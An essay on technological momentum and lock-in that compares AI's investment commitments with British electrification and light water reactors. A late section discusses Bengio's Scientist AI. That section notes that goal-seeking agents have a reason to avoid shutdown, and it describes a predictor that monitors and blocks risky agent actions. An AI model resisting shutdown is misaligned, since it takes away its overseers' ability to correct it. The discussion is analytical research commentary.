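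Hughes held that society shapes a technological system more when the system is young, and that the system shapes society more once it matures. A new utility has few customers and little capital, so its managers have to adapt to existing laws, streets and habits. A mature utility has trained a workforce, its managers have had a say in the rules, and its customers own appliances that are useless without it. On this view, constructivists are right about young systems and determinists are right about mature ones.

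Momentum is a weaker claim than determinism. Hughes wrote in 1987 that large systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum", and people can still redirect them with enough effort. Momentum also differs from lock-in, which keeps people with one design because switching to another costs too much. Lock-in requires a rival design, but a system with momentum can keep growing in its old direction without one, because salaries, loans and careers depend on it.

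An obvious weakness of the theory is that Hughes gave no way to measure momentum, so a historian can say that any system that survived had a lot of momentum and any system that changed had too little. The idea is useful only if it helps someone predict where resistance will come from.

### The same equipment in three cities

Early in the twentieth century, engineers in London, Berlin and Chicago built very different power systems, even though they could buy much the same equipment and had learned much the same physics.

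Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations and a high load factor, which is average demand as a share of peak demand. A utility needs enough generating capacity for its busiest hour. If demand averages 20 megawatts but peaks at 100, most of that capacity sits idle most of the time, and customers still pay for it. Serving a large area raises the load factor because customers use power at different times. Factories and trams use it by day, homes use it for lighting in the evening, and electrochemical works run around the clock.

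Greater London had 65 utilities and 70 generating stations, which averaged little more than 5,000 kilowatts each. They used 49 types of supply system, with 10 frequencies and 24 voltages for distribution alone. A Londoner could use several incompatible kinds of electricity in a day, at home, at work and in the street. Load factors were low and prices were high.

Hughes traced the small scale of Britain's electricity systems to Parliament, which from 1882 had given local authorities much of the control over supply. He found no technical cause, since British stations were small but well designed and British physics was excellent. Many of the local authorities had medieval boundaries. A parish could not easily regulate or buy out a company that had its power station in one district and its wires in another, so local politicians had good reason to keep systems small. In 1905, Parliament rejected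 a bill, backed by the Newcastle engineer Charles Merz, to give London a coherent supply.

Berlin had a few large stations, like Chicago, but the city government was closely involved. A private company supplied electricity under a contract that gave the city a share of the revenue, and in 1915 the city bought the business. In *Networks of power*, Hughes subtitled his chapter on Berlin "The Coordination of Technology and Politics", the one on Chicago "The Dominance of Technology", and the one on London "The Primacy of Politics". The Chicago subtitle is a little misleading, because politics mattered there too: Samuel Insull, who ran the city's utility, was among the American magnates who welcomed state regulation in return for a monopoly over a large area.

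Kennedy and Delargy (2025), in *The False Start*, put less weight on local government. They blame Britain's slow start mainly on a stock market crash in 1882, after which electrical firms struggled for years to raise money. They point out that some companies got round the law by stringing wires over rooftops, and that most of the competent companies that local authorities later bought had earned good returns. Their account convincingly explains why Britain began late, but not why London still had seventy stations a generation later. They accept that local regulation impeded larger systems for decades.

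Engineers could tolerate some of this variety because they had found ways to connect different systems. Edison's early stations supplied direct current at low voltage, which could not travel far because too much power was lost in the wires. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the loss to a hundredth, since the same power then needs only a tenth of the current and the loss rises with the square of the current. Transformers made it easy to raise the voltage of alternating current, which became the world standard. But many city centres were full of motors and wiring for direct current, so utilities installed converters that supplied these districts from the new alternating-current lines. This let them build the new system without scrapping the old one. Some customers in New York still received direct current until 2007.

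### How Britain got its grid

Dafoe uses British electricity as evidence that competition eventually overrides political choices. Citing Hughes, he told 80,000 Hours that local power systems suited British ideas of democracy and lasted until the Second World War, when they became too expensive and the country adopted more of a national grid. Britain did move in that direction, but his date is off by more than a decade, and the correct dates make conflict look less important.

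The First World War produced the plan. In 1917 Merz wrote most of a report for the Ministry of Reconstruction that compared the military struggle with the industrial one that would follow, and argued that Britain could not lead without regional power systems. Parliament passed an Electricity (Supply) Act in 1919. According to IESIS's *Principles for the formulation of policy for the Electricity System*, a paper from a Scottish engineering institution, opposition in the House of Lords left the new Electricity Commissioners with very little power, so they had to rely on persuasion. Bloomfield (2024), in *London Electricity Hub of Britain*, reports that they marked out 15 districts in which local undertakings were supposed to combine under joint authorities, but only four such authorities were ever formed.

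The decision came in peacetime. In January 1925 the government asked a committee of three under Lord Weir to review the problem, and it reported by early May. A table in its report showed Britain behind Tasmania and Shanghai in electricity use per head. The committee recommended a national transmission system, a Central Electricity Board to run it, and a single frequency of 50 cycles per second. Hansard (1926) records that the peer who presented the resulting bill to the House of Lords justified it by saying that Britain was "falling behind her industrial competitors". The Conservative government passed the bill despite opposition from some of its own members. One of them, George Balfour, chaired one of the largest electricity holding companies and argued that private firms could achieve the same ends.

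The bill became law in December 1926. The Board put up its first pylon near Edinburgh in July 1928 and its last in Hampshire in September 1933. By 1934, the grid served most parts of Britain, according to the Science Museum Group's *Central Electricity Board 1926*.

Dafoe's date fits local distribution better. The 1926 Act left local wires and customers to the existing companies and councils. The government proposed merging them in 1937, but small councils that faced abolition objected, and the Second World War then prevented legislation. Local supply by companies and councils therefore lasted until the state took over the whole industry in April 1948, three years after the war.

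Competition still played a part. Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, argues that energy security, and not just efficiency, had shaped British electrification policy since the First World War. That gives Dafoe some support on conflict as well. But Britain's excess of power stations did not lead to conquest or the loss of its markets. Comparisons with other countries persuaded a government to act, and it then needed compulsory powers that its predecessors had failed to get. Britain kept its costly preference for local control for 44 years after the 1882 Act, and gave up only part of it in 1926.

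The Board left the existing power stations with their owners. It chose the most efficient ones, told them when to run, bought their output and sold electricity back to local suppliers. Transformers connected its 132,000-volt lines to whatever voltage a town already used, so customers could keep their appliances. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* describes a different approach from Pennsylvania, where the governor proposed in 1925 that new, closely regulated companies should build giant power stations at the coal mines. Opposition from various interests stopped the plan. The British scheme probably succeeded partly because it took less away from existing owners.

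Transformers change voltage but not frequency, and the Board met the most resistance over frequency. North-east England ran at 40 cycles per second. Its system, built over more than a decade with Merz's help, was one of the best in the world and supplied industries that made about a third of Britain's iron and half its ships. Conversion meant altering or replacing generators and huge numbers of motors. The first cost estimate for the whole country was £10.5 million. By 1930 the estimate for the north-east alone had reached £9 million, and a member of Merz's own firm advised against going ahead. Engineers considered linking the region through frequency converters but found them impractical. The government paid for much of the work with grants meant to relieve unemployment, and the region joined the grid's trading system in July 1938.

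Local politicians were the obvious opponents of a national system, but some of the most stubborn resistance came from the north-east, where integration had already succeeded. This fits Hughes's theory well, because the north-east had invested more than places with bad systems and had less to gain from the change. The grid was nevertheless worth having. IESIS reports that by 1938 spare generating plant had fallen from 80 to about 15 per cent, and the cost of generation had fallen by 24 per cent.

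### What has redirected mature systems

Hughes thought it took something on the scale of a war to break a system's momentum. Sovacool and colleagues collected cases of what happened to large systems after they matured, and found a wider range of causes. They group the outcomes into reconfiguration, in which the managers adapt and stay in control; contestation, in which others challenge that control; and decline.

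Within days, an accident can change how people run a system. In October 2000 a broken rail caused a fatal crash at Hatfield, north of London. Managers imposed emergency speed limits at 81 places the same day. Within a week they had found cracked rails at 1,850 sites. By the end of November they had found them at 3,400 sites and had speed limits in place at 850. The government and the industry later restructured the railway's finances and institutions, but Britain kept the railway on the same routes.

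Outside competitors usually take longer to redirect a power system. In South Africa, the state utility Eskom controlled almost the whole electricity system until the government began buying power from independent producers in 2011. Contracts for more than 5,000 megawatts followed, and bid prices for solar and onshore wind fell by more than half in three years. Eskom delayed signing some of the agreements. As of 2018, Sovacool and colleagues could not tell whether Eskom would adapt or decline.

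Some systems do get replaced completely. Electric streetcars provided all public transport in American cities in 1914. By 1937 only 4 per cent of cities with public transport relied on streetcars alone, and half had only buses. British coal declined over decades, under pressure from clean-air laws after the London smog of 1952, cheap oil and gas, and a government hostile to the miners. In both cases people had another way to get the transport or energy they needed.

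Sovacool and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their categories, so the cases can't show how often each outcome occurs. Their scheme also lets a system move between phases in almost any order, so it is hard to refute. Their more useful point is that a system keeps its momentum only while the people who benefit from it spend money and effort to protect it. They conclude that established systems rarely decline completely, so it is important to understand how managers reconfigure them and how others contest them.

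### The momentum behind AI

Frontier AI is also a system by Hughes's definition. Besides the models, it includes chip factories, data centres, power stations, lenders, researchers and customers' software, and much of it is new. If Hughes is right, developers should find it harder to change direction as these parts grow together.

According to Parekh's figures for November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have already committed more than $1.6 trillion to computing between them. At the start of the year, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta told investors to expect a combined capital spend of roughly $500 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres and the equipment in them. Cloud companies and their lenders own many of the buildings and chips that developers use, and they need developers to keep paying for them.

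Some contracts also bind companies to each other for years. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use six gigawatts' worth of chips from AMD, and AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages as the purchases and AMD's share price reached set targets. Both companies therefore gain if OpenAI expands on schedule. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner had closed in 2019 and planned to restart. The agreement commits Microsoft to buying electricity into the 2040s, though its managers can't know what AI models will look like by then.

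A stock market listing adds another source of pressure. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have had public shareholders for years, and in 2026 Anthropic filed to join them. A private company can explain a costly delay to a fairly small number of investors. At a public company, the delay can lower the share price within hours, and employees who own shares see the loss too. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh other aims against profit, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects some of its board. A listed company also faces legal penalties if it misleads investors about its risks. These protections have not yet been tested by a falling share price.

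Customers add momentum when they rebuild their work around AI. A company that has trained its staff to work with models, or has stopped hiring people to do what the models do, can't easily go back. But it can change suppliers more easily than a Tyneside shipyard could have changed its motors, since developers offer similar interfaces and many customers already use more than one model. Customers therefore probably depend more on AI in general than on any one developer. This makes it harder for a developer to steer, because the industry is hard to slow down and a developer that slows down alone has little to keep its customers from leaving.

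### What developers can still change in weeks

This momentum mostly affects the scale of AI and how fast it grows, and has much less effect on how a particular model behaves. Developers can make a model refuse more requests without rebuilding a data centre. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, using the same chips. Developers can change rules about access as quickly. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based, without needing new equipment.

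Even delaying a training run doesn't have to leave much capital idle, because developers can often use many of the same chips to answer customers' questions or do safety research. Their contracts do require them to find some paying use for the computing. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay its next big training run by at least six weeks, which was short compared with commitments that run for years.

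Some AI safeguards, like transformers on Britain's grid, can be added to a system that is already running. A filter that checks requests before they reach a model, for example, does not require customers to replace their software or the developer to replace its model. Other safeguards, like a change of frequency, would require many companies to replace things they have already paid for. If governments required every advanced chip to carry hardware that reported how its owner used it, the rule would be fairly cheap to apply to new chips and very expensive to apply to the millions already installed. Anyone who favours such a rule has a reason to press for it early, as von Miller did in Bavaria.

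The changeable parts still depend on the rest, however. A developer with large fixed payments needs revenue to meet them, and that revenue comes from releasing models and having people use them. Its staff could be able to switch off a dangerous feature in an afternoon but hesitate for weeks because a payment is due. Capital spending puts pressure on safety choices mainly through this need for revenue. The pressure should be greatest on choices that reduce sales, such as withholding a model, and small on choices that customers hardly notice.

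### When investors write it all off

Heavy investment doesn't guarantee momentum, because investors can lose the money quickly. This happened in the British electrical crash that Kennedy and Delargy describe. In 1882 investors put £2.2 million into 39 electrical ventures in London, and about half went to Anglo-American Brush and the companies that had bought rights to its lighting system. That August Brush's directors paid out the cash it had collected from those companies as a special dividend, along with a bonus for themselves. By December they were asking shareholders for money to repay bank loans. By the end of 1885 all but one of the companies that had bought rights had gone into liquidation, and their shareholders had recovered less than a tenth of their investment. Large-scale electricity supply in Britain did not begin until 1888.

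AI has some of the same fragility. Companies generally write off AI chips over five or six years, whereas they can use a power station for decades. They have to keep replacing the chips, so the system would begin to shrink within a few years if lenders and shareholders lost confidence. This is a serious objection to treating $1.6 trillion of commitments as a fixed mass. Some of the companies that made those commitments could not pay them out of current revenue, and suppliers may have to renegotiate if growth slows.

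The comparison with 1882 is limited because British electricity then had few customers and hardly any trained workers, and so little of what Hughes meant by mass. In a more developed industry, a crash can ruin the owners while the equipment stays in use. Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on undersea fibre-optic cables, went bankrupt in 2002. A Singapore company bought control of it the following year for $250 million, and the cables kept carrying traffic. Data centres could also be sold after a crash, and owners who bought them cheaply could charge less for computing.

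A crash might slow AI more than any developer's safety choice has, but it would not give developers more control over where AI goes. The British electrical firms that survived the crash of 1882 took small jobs and had little money for new ideas. An AI developer in that position would probably cut the work that brought in the least revenue, which could easily include some of its safety research.

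## Lock-in: how one reactor design shut out the others

More than four-fifths of the world's nuclear power reactors are light water reactors, a type that American engineers first made practical for submarines. Britain, France and Canada developed other types in the same years, and some engineers thought those were better or safer. Economists who study lock-in have used the case to show how an inferior design can become dominant and stay dominant because switching to a rival costs more than any single adopter will pay. If something similar is happening in AI, a company that wanted to build a safer kind of system might already be too far behind.

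### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of lock-in and published it in the *Economic Journal* in 1989. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version, describes two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. Each must immediately choose A or B and keep it. Half of them, the R adopters, initially prefer A, and the other half, the S adopters, prefer B.

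Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more attractive as more people adopt them. One reason is that engineers improve a design as users gain experience with it. Another is compatibility. The encyclopedia article *path dependence* gives the example of railway track, where a gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it. Arthur's payoffs are as follows.

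| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S adopter | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology. The terms beginning with a and b give what each technology is worth to an adopter before anyone else has it, and r and s give how much each earlier adopter adds. An S adopter gives up B for A when A's lead outweighs her original preference:

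nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

An R adopter gives up A for B when B's lead is large enough:

nB − nA > (aR − bR) / r

Once either condition holds, both kinds of adopter choose the leader. Each choice then adds to the lead, so the other technology never recovers.

Suppose everyone values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 5, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value. The threshold is 5 divided by 2, or 2.5, so once a technology leads by three adopters, everyone who follows chooses it. If the first five arrivals are R, S, R, R and R, A leads by four to one. The next S adopter would get 5 + (2 × 4) = 13 from A and 10 + (2 × 1) = 12 from B, and so would choose A. The S adopter after that would get 15 from A and 12 from B.

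The same adopters can produce different outcomes depending on the order in which they arrive. If four R adopters, who prefer technology A, alternate with four S adopters, who prefer B, each technology gets four users. If three R adopters come first, all eight people choose A, and if three S adopters come first, all eight choose B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online summary, treats A's lead as a random walk that ends when it reaches either threshold, which here is a lead of three for A or B. A's chance of winning starts at one-half, then rises to two-thirds with a lead of one and five-sixths with a lead of two.

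Neither technology is better for everyone in that example, but Arthur also describes a simpler case, in which all adopters are alike and the worse technology can win. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with each adoption, while B is worth 8 and gains 3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after. The first ten adopters get a total of 145, but would have got 215 if they had all chosen B. Each of them took the better option available at the time. A subsidy of 3 to the first adopter would have led them to choose B, and later adopters would then have chosen B without a subsidy. After ten people have chosen A, the eleventh would need a subsidy of more than 12 to choose B, and the next few adopters would need subsidies too.

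### When lock-in does not happen

Lock-in depends on returns that keep increasing as adoption grows. If returns are constant, each adopter follows their own preference, and the market ends up about evenly split. If returns diminish, adopters turn back towards the neglected technology. For example, hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, which leaves room for other sources. Arthur adds that two technologies can share a market if their returns increase for a while and then level off.

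Alternatives are also more likely to survive when adopters have very different needs, because people with strong preferences switch only when the leading technology has an enormous lead. For example, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s. The ring frame was more efficient, but the mule could handle a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades. Lock-in is also less certain when there are few adopters, since adoption may end before either technology has a decisive lead.

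Arthur kept the model simple by assuming that nobody owned either technology or could set its price, and that adopters could not wait or look ahead. These assumptions exclude most of the ways people escape lock-in. The owner of a better design can sell it at a loss to early customers and recover the money later. Buyers can agree on a standard, or a government can impose one.

### The dispute over real cases

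In the 1990s the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that lock-in was much easier to find in models than in history. They accepted that early events can decide later outcomes. Often this does no harm, as with the side of the road on which a country drives. In other cases people come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that lock-in is a market failure only when somebody could have avoided the error at the time and doing so would have been worthwhile. They found few such cases, if any.

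The QWERTY keyboard was the most famous supposed case of lock-in. Arthur mentions a report that the rival Dvorak keyboard was 35 per cent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis found that much of the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard was poor and that its inventor, August Dvorak, had probably been involved in the US Navy study that favoured it most. A government test in 1956 found no good reason to retrain typists on Dvorak. The online summary of Arthur's model also lists VHS as an inferior technology that won. But Sony's Betamax went on sale first, and VHS tapes could soon hold a whole film when Betamax tapes could not.

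These are good objections to two overused examples. The general argument is weaker, because it demands proof that critics of a winning technology can rarely provide. If nobody developed the losing design, nobody knows how good it would have become. Liebowitz and Margolis also expect the owner of a better technology to pay people to adopt it, because the owner can profit later. But the owner of a safer reactor can't charge everyone it protects from an accident. So even if markets are fairly good at escaping lock-in to a slow keyboard, they may be bad at escaping lock-in to a dangerous machine.

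Dafoe also thinks people often overstate path dependence, or how much a later outcome depends on the order of earlier events. This fits his emphasis on competition, since over a long enough period some firm or country should be willing to pay for a switch that brings a large advantage. But this argument holds only if whoever pays for the switch gets the advantage.

### A reactor for submarines

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) illustrates the theory with the history of nuclear power. In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split other atoms. Most designs use a moderator to slow the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting atoms, and a coolant to carry the heat away. In a light water reactor, ordinary water does both jobs. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched fuel, which contains a higher share of the uranium that splits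 easily. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer, so Canada's heavy water reactors could run on natural uranium. The early British and French gas-graphite reactors, which used graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide as the coolant, could too.

Military needs shaped all of these programmes. NEI Magazine, a trade journal, says that operators could refuel gas-cooled and heavy water reactors while they were running, which suited countries that wanted plutonium for weapons. The US Navy wanted a compact engine for submarines. Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, favoured the pressurised water reactor, a type of light water reactor in which high pressure stops the water from boiling. The Navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf*. That reactor was better in some ways but less reliable, and the Navy chose water. By the end of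 1960, according to Cowan, the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction.

Rickover's work led directly to the first large American civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. He had been working on a reactor for an aircraft carrier and proposed the civilian plant to keep that work going if the carrier project stopped. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear research, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument.

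Government support helped too. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a report for the US energy department, describe research spending, subsidised demonstration plants and a law that limited what the industry would owe after an accident. They think this limit had been worth at least as much by 2005 as all the Commission's research on civilian reactors from 1954 to 1972, although the estimate is very uncertain. In Europe, American subsidies applied only to reactor types that had been tested in the United States.

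General Electric and Westinghouse then began selling complete plants at a fixed price and bore any extra costs themselves. General Electric promised that its Oyster Creek plant, announced in 1963, would produce electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent below the figure the Commission had given a year earlier. The two companies lost a lot of money on 14 such plants. But utilities took the low prices as a sign of what reactors cost, and many went on to order plants without a fixed price.

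By the time the first full-scale commercial plants were running, at the end of the 1960s, American utilities had already ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. Cowan reports that in 1968 the largest light water reactor that had run for at least a year had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to have 926. Neither Americans nor Europeans had much operating experience to go on. Europeans saw the American orders as evidence that light water worked, and Americans were encouraged in turn when Europeans gave up their own designs for it.

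This history fits Arthur's model only loosely. The Navy was not one small adopter who happened to arrive early, and the Commission had narrowed the field before utilities made their choices. It is also unclear how far returns increased. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 per cent, and completing the second by a further 4 per cent. But Gillespie and colleagues show that real construction costs rose throughout the period. Both findings could be right, because utilities ordered bigger and more complicated plants, regulators asked for more safety equipment, and about half the utilities bought only one reactor and so had little chance to learn. The most reliable effect of each order was probably to increase other buyers' confidence.

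### Britain and France

Britain opened its first gas-graphite power station, Calder Hall, in 1956, and for some years it had more experience of nuclear electricity than any other country. In 1965 it chose an advanced gas-cooled reactor over an American light water design. The new reactor used enriched fuel and ran hotter than its earlier reactors. The first station ordered, Dungeness B, took about 18 years to produce any electricity, but Cowan notes that from the mid-1980s the advanced gas-cooled reactor looked more reliable than the other technologies. By then Britain was already planning a light water reactor at Sizewell, which began operating in 1995.

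France gave up its gas-graphite design sooner. It had hoped that Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, would help spread the design across the continent. The French atomic energy agency wanted to keep the design, which didn't depend on American enriched uranium, while the state electricity company wanted cheaper plants. In 1969 the government sided with the electricity company, and France went on to build more than fifty pressurised water reactors.

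France and Britain had working reactors, trained engineers and governments willing to pay for national independence, yet both still adopted light water. A country that kept its own design would have had to bear the full cost of developing it, while the owners of light-water designs could spread their costs over customers in many countries. But the British reactors were also late and expensive for reasons unrelated to lock-in, including poor management and a design that was incomplete when construction began. Lock-in was one of their problems, but light water might well have beaten them without it.

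### Was light water a mistake?

Cowan writes that experts considered light water inferior. He defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the one to survive. This definition is sensible, but applying it requires knowing how heavy water or gas-graphite reactors would have performed after decades of equal investment. In Cowan's figures, which run to 1987, heavy water reactors produced a larger share of their potential output than light water reactors, but the gap narrowed when he compared country averages. Gillespie and colleagues view the alternatives less favourably. In the Commission's experiments and demonstration plants, light water was the most economical and reliable type, and the others failed. But the Navy had already spent heavily on light water before those trials, so they can't show whether it was the better design or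 just had a head start. The claim that light water was inferior is plausible for some uses but unproven overall.

It is just as hard to show that light water was less safe. A light water reactor's small, powerful core is useful in a submarine but a hazard on land, because the fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown and can melt within hours if the water is lost, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Gas-graphite reactors have large cores full of graphite that warms up slowly, which gives operators more time. But when a light water reactor loses its water, it also loses its moderator, and the chain reaction stops. In Canada's heavy water reactors, boiling in the coolant speeds up the reaction slightly. Some fuel melted in a French gas-graphite reactor at Saint-Laurent in 1969, and the worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, involved a Soviet design with a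 graphite moderator. The rivals available in 1960 had different dangers, and nobody has shown that they were safer.

By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, choosing light water was an avoidable error only if people could have known at the time that another design was better. Cowan cites a 1954 summary of reactor studies that put the cost of electricity at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour for a boiling water reactor and 0.68 for a pressurised water reactor, the two forms of light water reactor, compared with 0.65 for a fast breeder and 1.03 for a sodium-graphite reactor. According to the summary, even the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive might be within the margin of uncertainty. The choice of light water was therefore at most a regrettable outcome, not an avoidable error.

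Utilities knew in 1968 that they were ordering reactors more than four times as large as any that had run for a year. They could have waited for results, and the manufacturers could have built a few large plants before selling dozens. Waiting would have kept other designs competing for longer and would probably have saved money whichever design won. The best-supported criticism of the industry is therefore that it committed to light water before it had the evidence, and this holds even if light water was the right choice.

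### The safer designs that came later

After Three Mile Island, engineers promoted "inherently safe" reactors, which would rely on physics rather than pumps and operators to prevent a meltdown. One type is a small gas-cooled reactor with fuel in heat-resistant pebbles. If cooling stops, the chain reaction dies down as the fuel gets hotter, and the remaining heat escapes through the walls before the fuel is damaged. Park (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

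Park's claim is a little too strong, since engineers did develop some other designs, though none has displaced the light-water reactor. Germany ran a small pebble reactor for two decades and then a larger one, which closed in 1989 after technical problems and a dispute over money. In 2023, China began full operation of a commercial demonstration plant with two pebble reactors, and operators cut off the cooling in tests to show that the reactors could cool by themselves.

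NEI Magazine gives several reasons why other designs did not displace light-water reactors. Accidents damaged confidence in nuclear power as a whole, so governments cancelled plants instead of ordering different ones. Regulators had also written their rules for light-water reactors, particularly in countries that followed the detailed American approach, and new designs had to meet those rules. The article suggests that challengers start in niches such as industrial heat or waste management, where they can gain experience without having to compete with light-water reactors on the price of electricity.

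Light-water reactors also became safer. Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, stores water above the reactor, so that gravity and natural circulation can cool it for three days without pumps or operators. Improvements like this reduce the benefit of switching to another design. An established design can stay dominant if engineers give it enough of a rival's advantages, and it is then hard to tell whether lock-in has prevented safety or only changed how engineers achieve it.

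### Scientist AI as the shut-out design

Scientist AI is the clearest candidate for a safer AI design that might lose in this way. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed it with Cohen and other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They object to the industry's focus on agents, which are systems that plan and act to achieve goals. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Scientist AI would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. People could use it for scientific research, as a check on the actions of AI agents, and to help design more capable AI safely.

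Bengio's group thinks language models can pick up human drives from the text they first learn to predict, and that training on human feedback then teaches them to influence people. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a different procedure. Software first rewrites the training text to separate facts from what people have said. If a company's website calls its product safe, the software records that the company made this claim on a certain date, but not whether the claim is true. Developers then train a model, the Predictor, to estimate how likely any statement is to be true given this evidence. The effects of its answers on the world never count towards its training, so training doesn't reward it for slanting them.

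The system around the Predictor checks each answer or action before allowing it. It compares the odds of a specified harm if the action goes ahead with the odds if it does not. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent if the system does nothing and 1 per cent if it acts. Acting multiplies the odds of harm by about ten, so the system withholds the action if its operators have set the limit at a factor of five.

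The 2026 paper also argues mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm while passing this check, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that very few possible Predictors do this, and that nothing in training would favour them. From these assumptions, it proves that the chance of getting one is small. The proof applies to a real system only if its assumptions hold there, and nobody has yet built such a system. The paper specifies what the text-rewriting software must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. It also excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. Anyone could turn the Predictor into part of an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal, carrying it out and reporting the result.

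That last point is the most serious obstacle to replacing agents with Scientist AI. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act will be more useful than systems that only advise, because customers want the job done and waiting for a human to act on advice is slow. Bengio and his co-authors agree that competition favours more agentic systems, but see this as a reason for governments to intervene. If they are right, the pressure against Scientist AI differs from what Arthur described. Customers would choose agents even if neither design had a head start, because agents are more useful to them and much of the risk falls on other people.

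It is too early to say that anyone has shut Scientist AI out. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. This is a large sum for a non-profit laboratory, but Anthropic and OpenAI have committed more than five thousand times as much to computing.

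In 1953 Rickover complained that reactors on paper were always simple, small and cheap, while real ones were late, expensive and complicated. Comparing Scientist AI with today's agents is difficult for a similar reason, because Scientist AI is still mostly on paper. Its supporters can point to known faults in today's agents, but nobody can yet say what faults a working Scientist AI would have.

LawZero has chosen a sensible way into the market. According to Be Giant, Scientist AI will first be used to watch other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. NEI Magazine recommends a similar niche strategy for new reactors. *AI Safety* (2026) also treats Scientist AI as a supervisor within a larger system that has independent checks and operational controls. A developer could gain some of Scientist AI's safety benefits while keeping its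 own agents. If this works well, developers will also have one less reason to replace those agents.

### Is AI research narrowing?

Lock-in could block existing proposals such as Scientist AI, and it could also stop researchers from developing alternatives that nobody has thought of yet. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos looked for signs of this by using the words in a large collection of research papers to measure how varied the topics were. Variety had stopped growing in the years before their study, even though the number of papers was rising fast. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones and had more influence on other researchers. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing, and did less work on other methods and on the social effects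 of AI.

This is reasonable evidence that the field had concentrated on one approach, but it doesn't show that the approach was wrong. Researchers also crowd into a method when it works, and deep learning has worked far better since 2020 than most of its critics expected. The study also can't show whether any neglected method would have been safer. Finding out would have required funding that method's development, as with heavy water reactors.

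Hardware can also favour one design over others. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware. Neural networks, for example, advanced quickly once researchers could train them on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Chips have since become more specialised for the calculations that neural networks use. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google found that capsule networks, a new kind of neural network that needed different calculations, ran badly on existing chips and software, partly because engineers had spent years speeding up the standard ones.

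This matches Arthur's model more closely than the reactor case does. Every researcher who uses the standard method gives chip designers and programmers another reason to improve it, and the improvements attract more researchers. This feedback probably does little harm to Scientist AI, whose Predictor would itself be a neural network and could run on much the same chips. The hardware is a bigger obstacle to proposals to replace neural networks with something easier to inspect.

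AI developers also get to choose again much sooner than utilities did, since a utility may keep a reactor for sixty years and a developer usually replaces its best model within a year or so. Each replacement is an opportunity to change the design, although staff, software and training data all make it easier to build another version of the old one. These opportunities would matter less if agents sped up AI research, because companies that use agents would improve them faster than anyone could improve an alternative. Arthur's calculations suggest that a small amount of public money has its greatest effect before that happens. LawZero's funding is a bet of this kind, and the money could go to a design that would have lost anyway.

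### Publishing weights can't be undone

People sometimes also describe a developer's decision to publish a model's weights as lock-in. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists the choice between open and closed models among the early decisions that will shape AI's later path. That choice may well shape it, but publication is also irreversible in a much simpler way, because the developer can't recall the copies.

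Lock-in persists because switching is expensive, so enough money or coordination can end it, as when France paid to replace its gas-graphite programme. But no amount of money can retrieve every copy of a published file. Publication is also irreversible even if only one person downloads the model, while lock-in needs many adopters. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. The release was already permanent, although Meta had not chosen to publish the weights openly and no market had settled on Llama.

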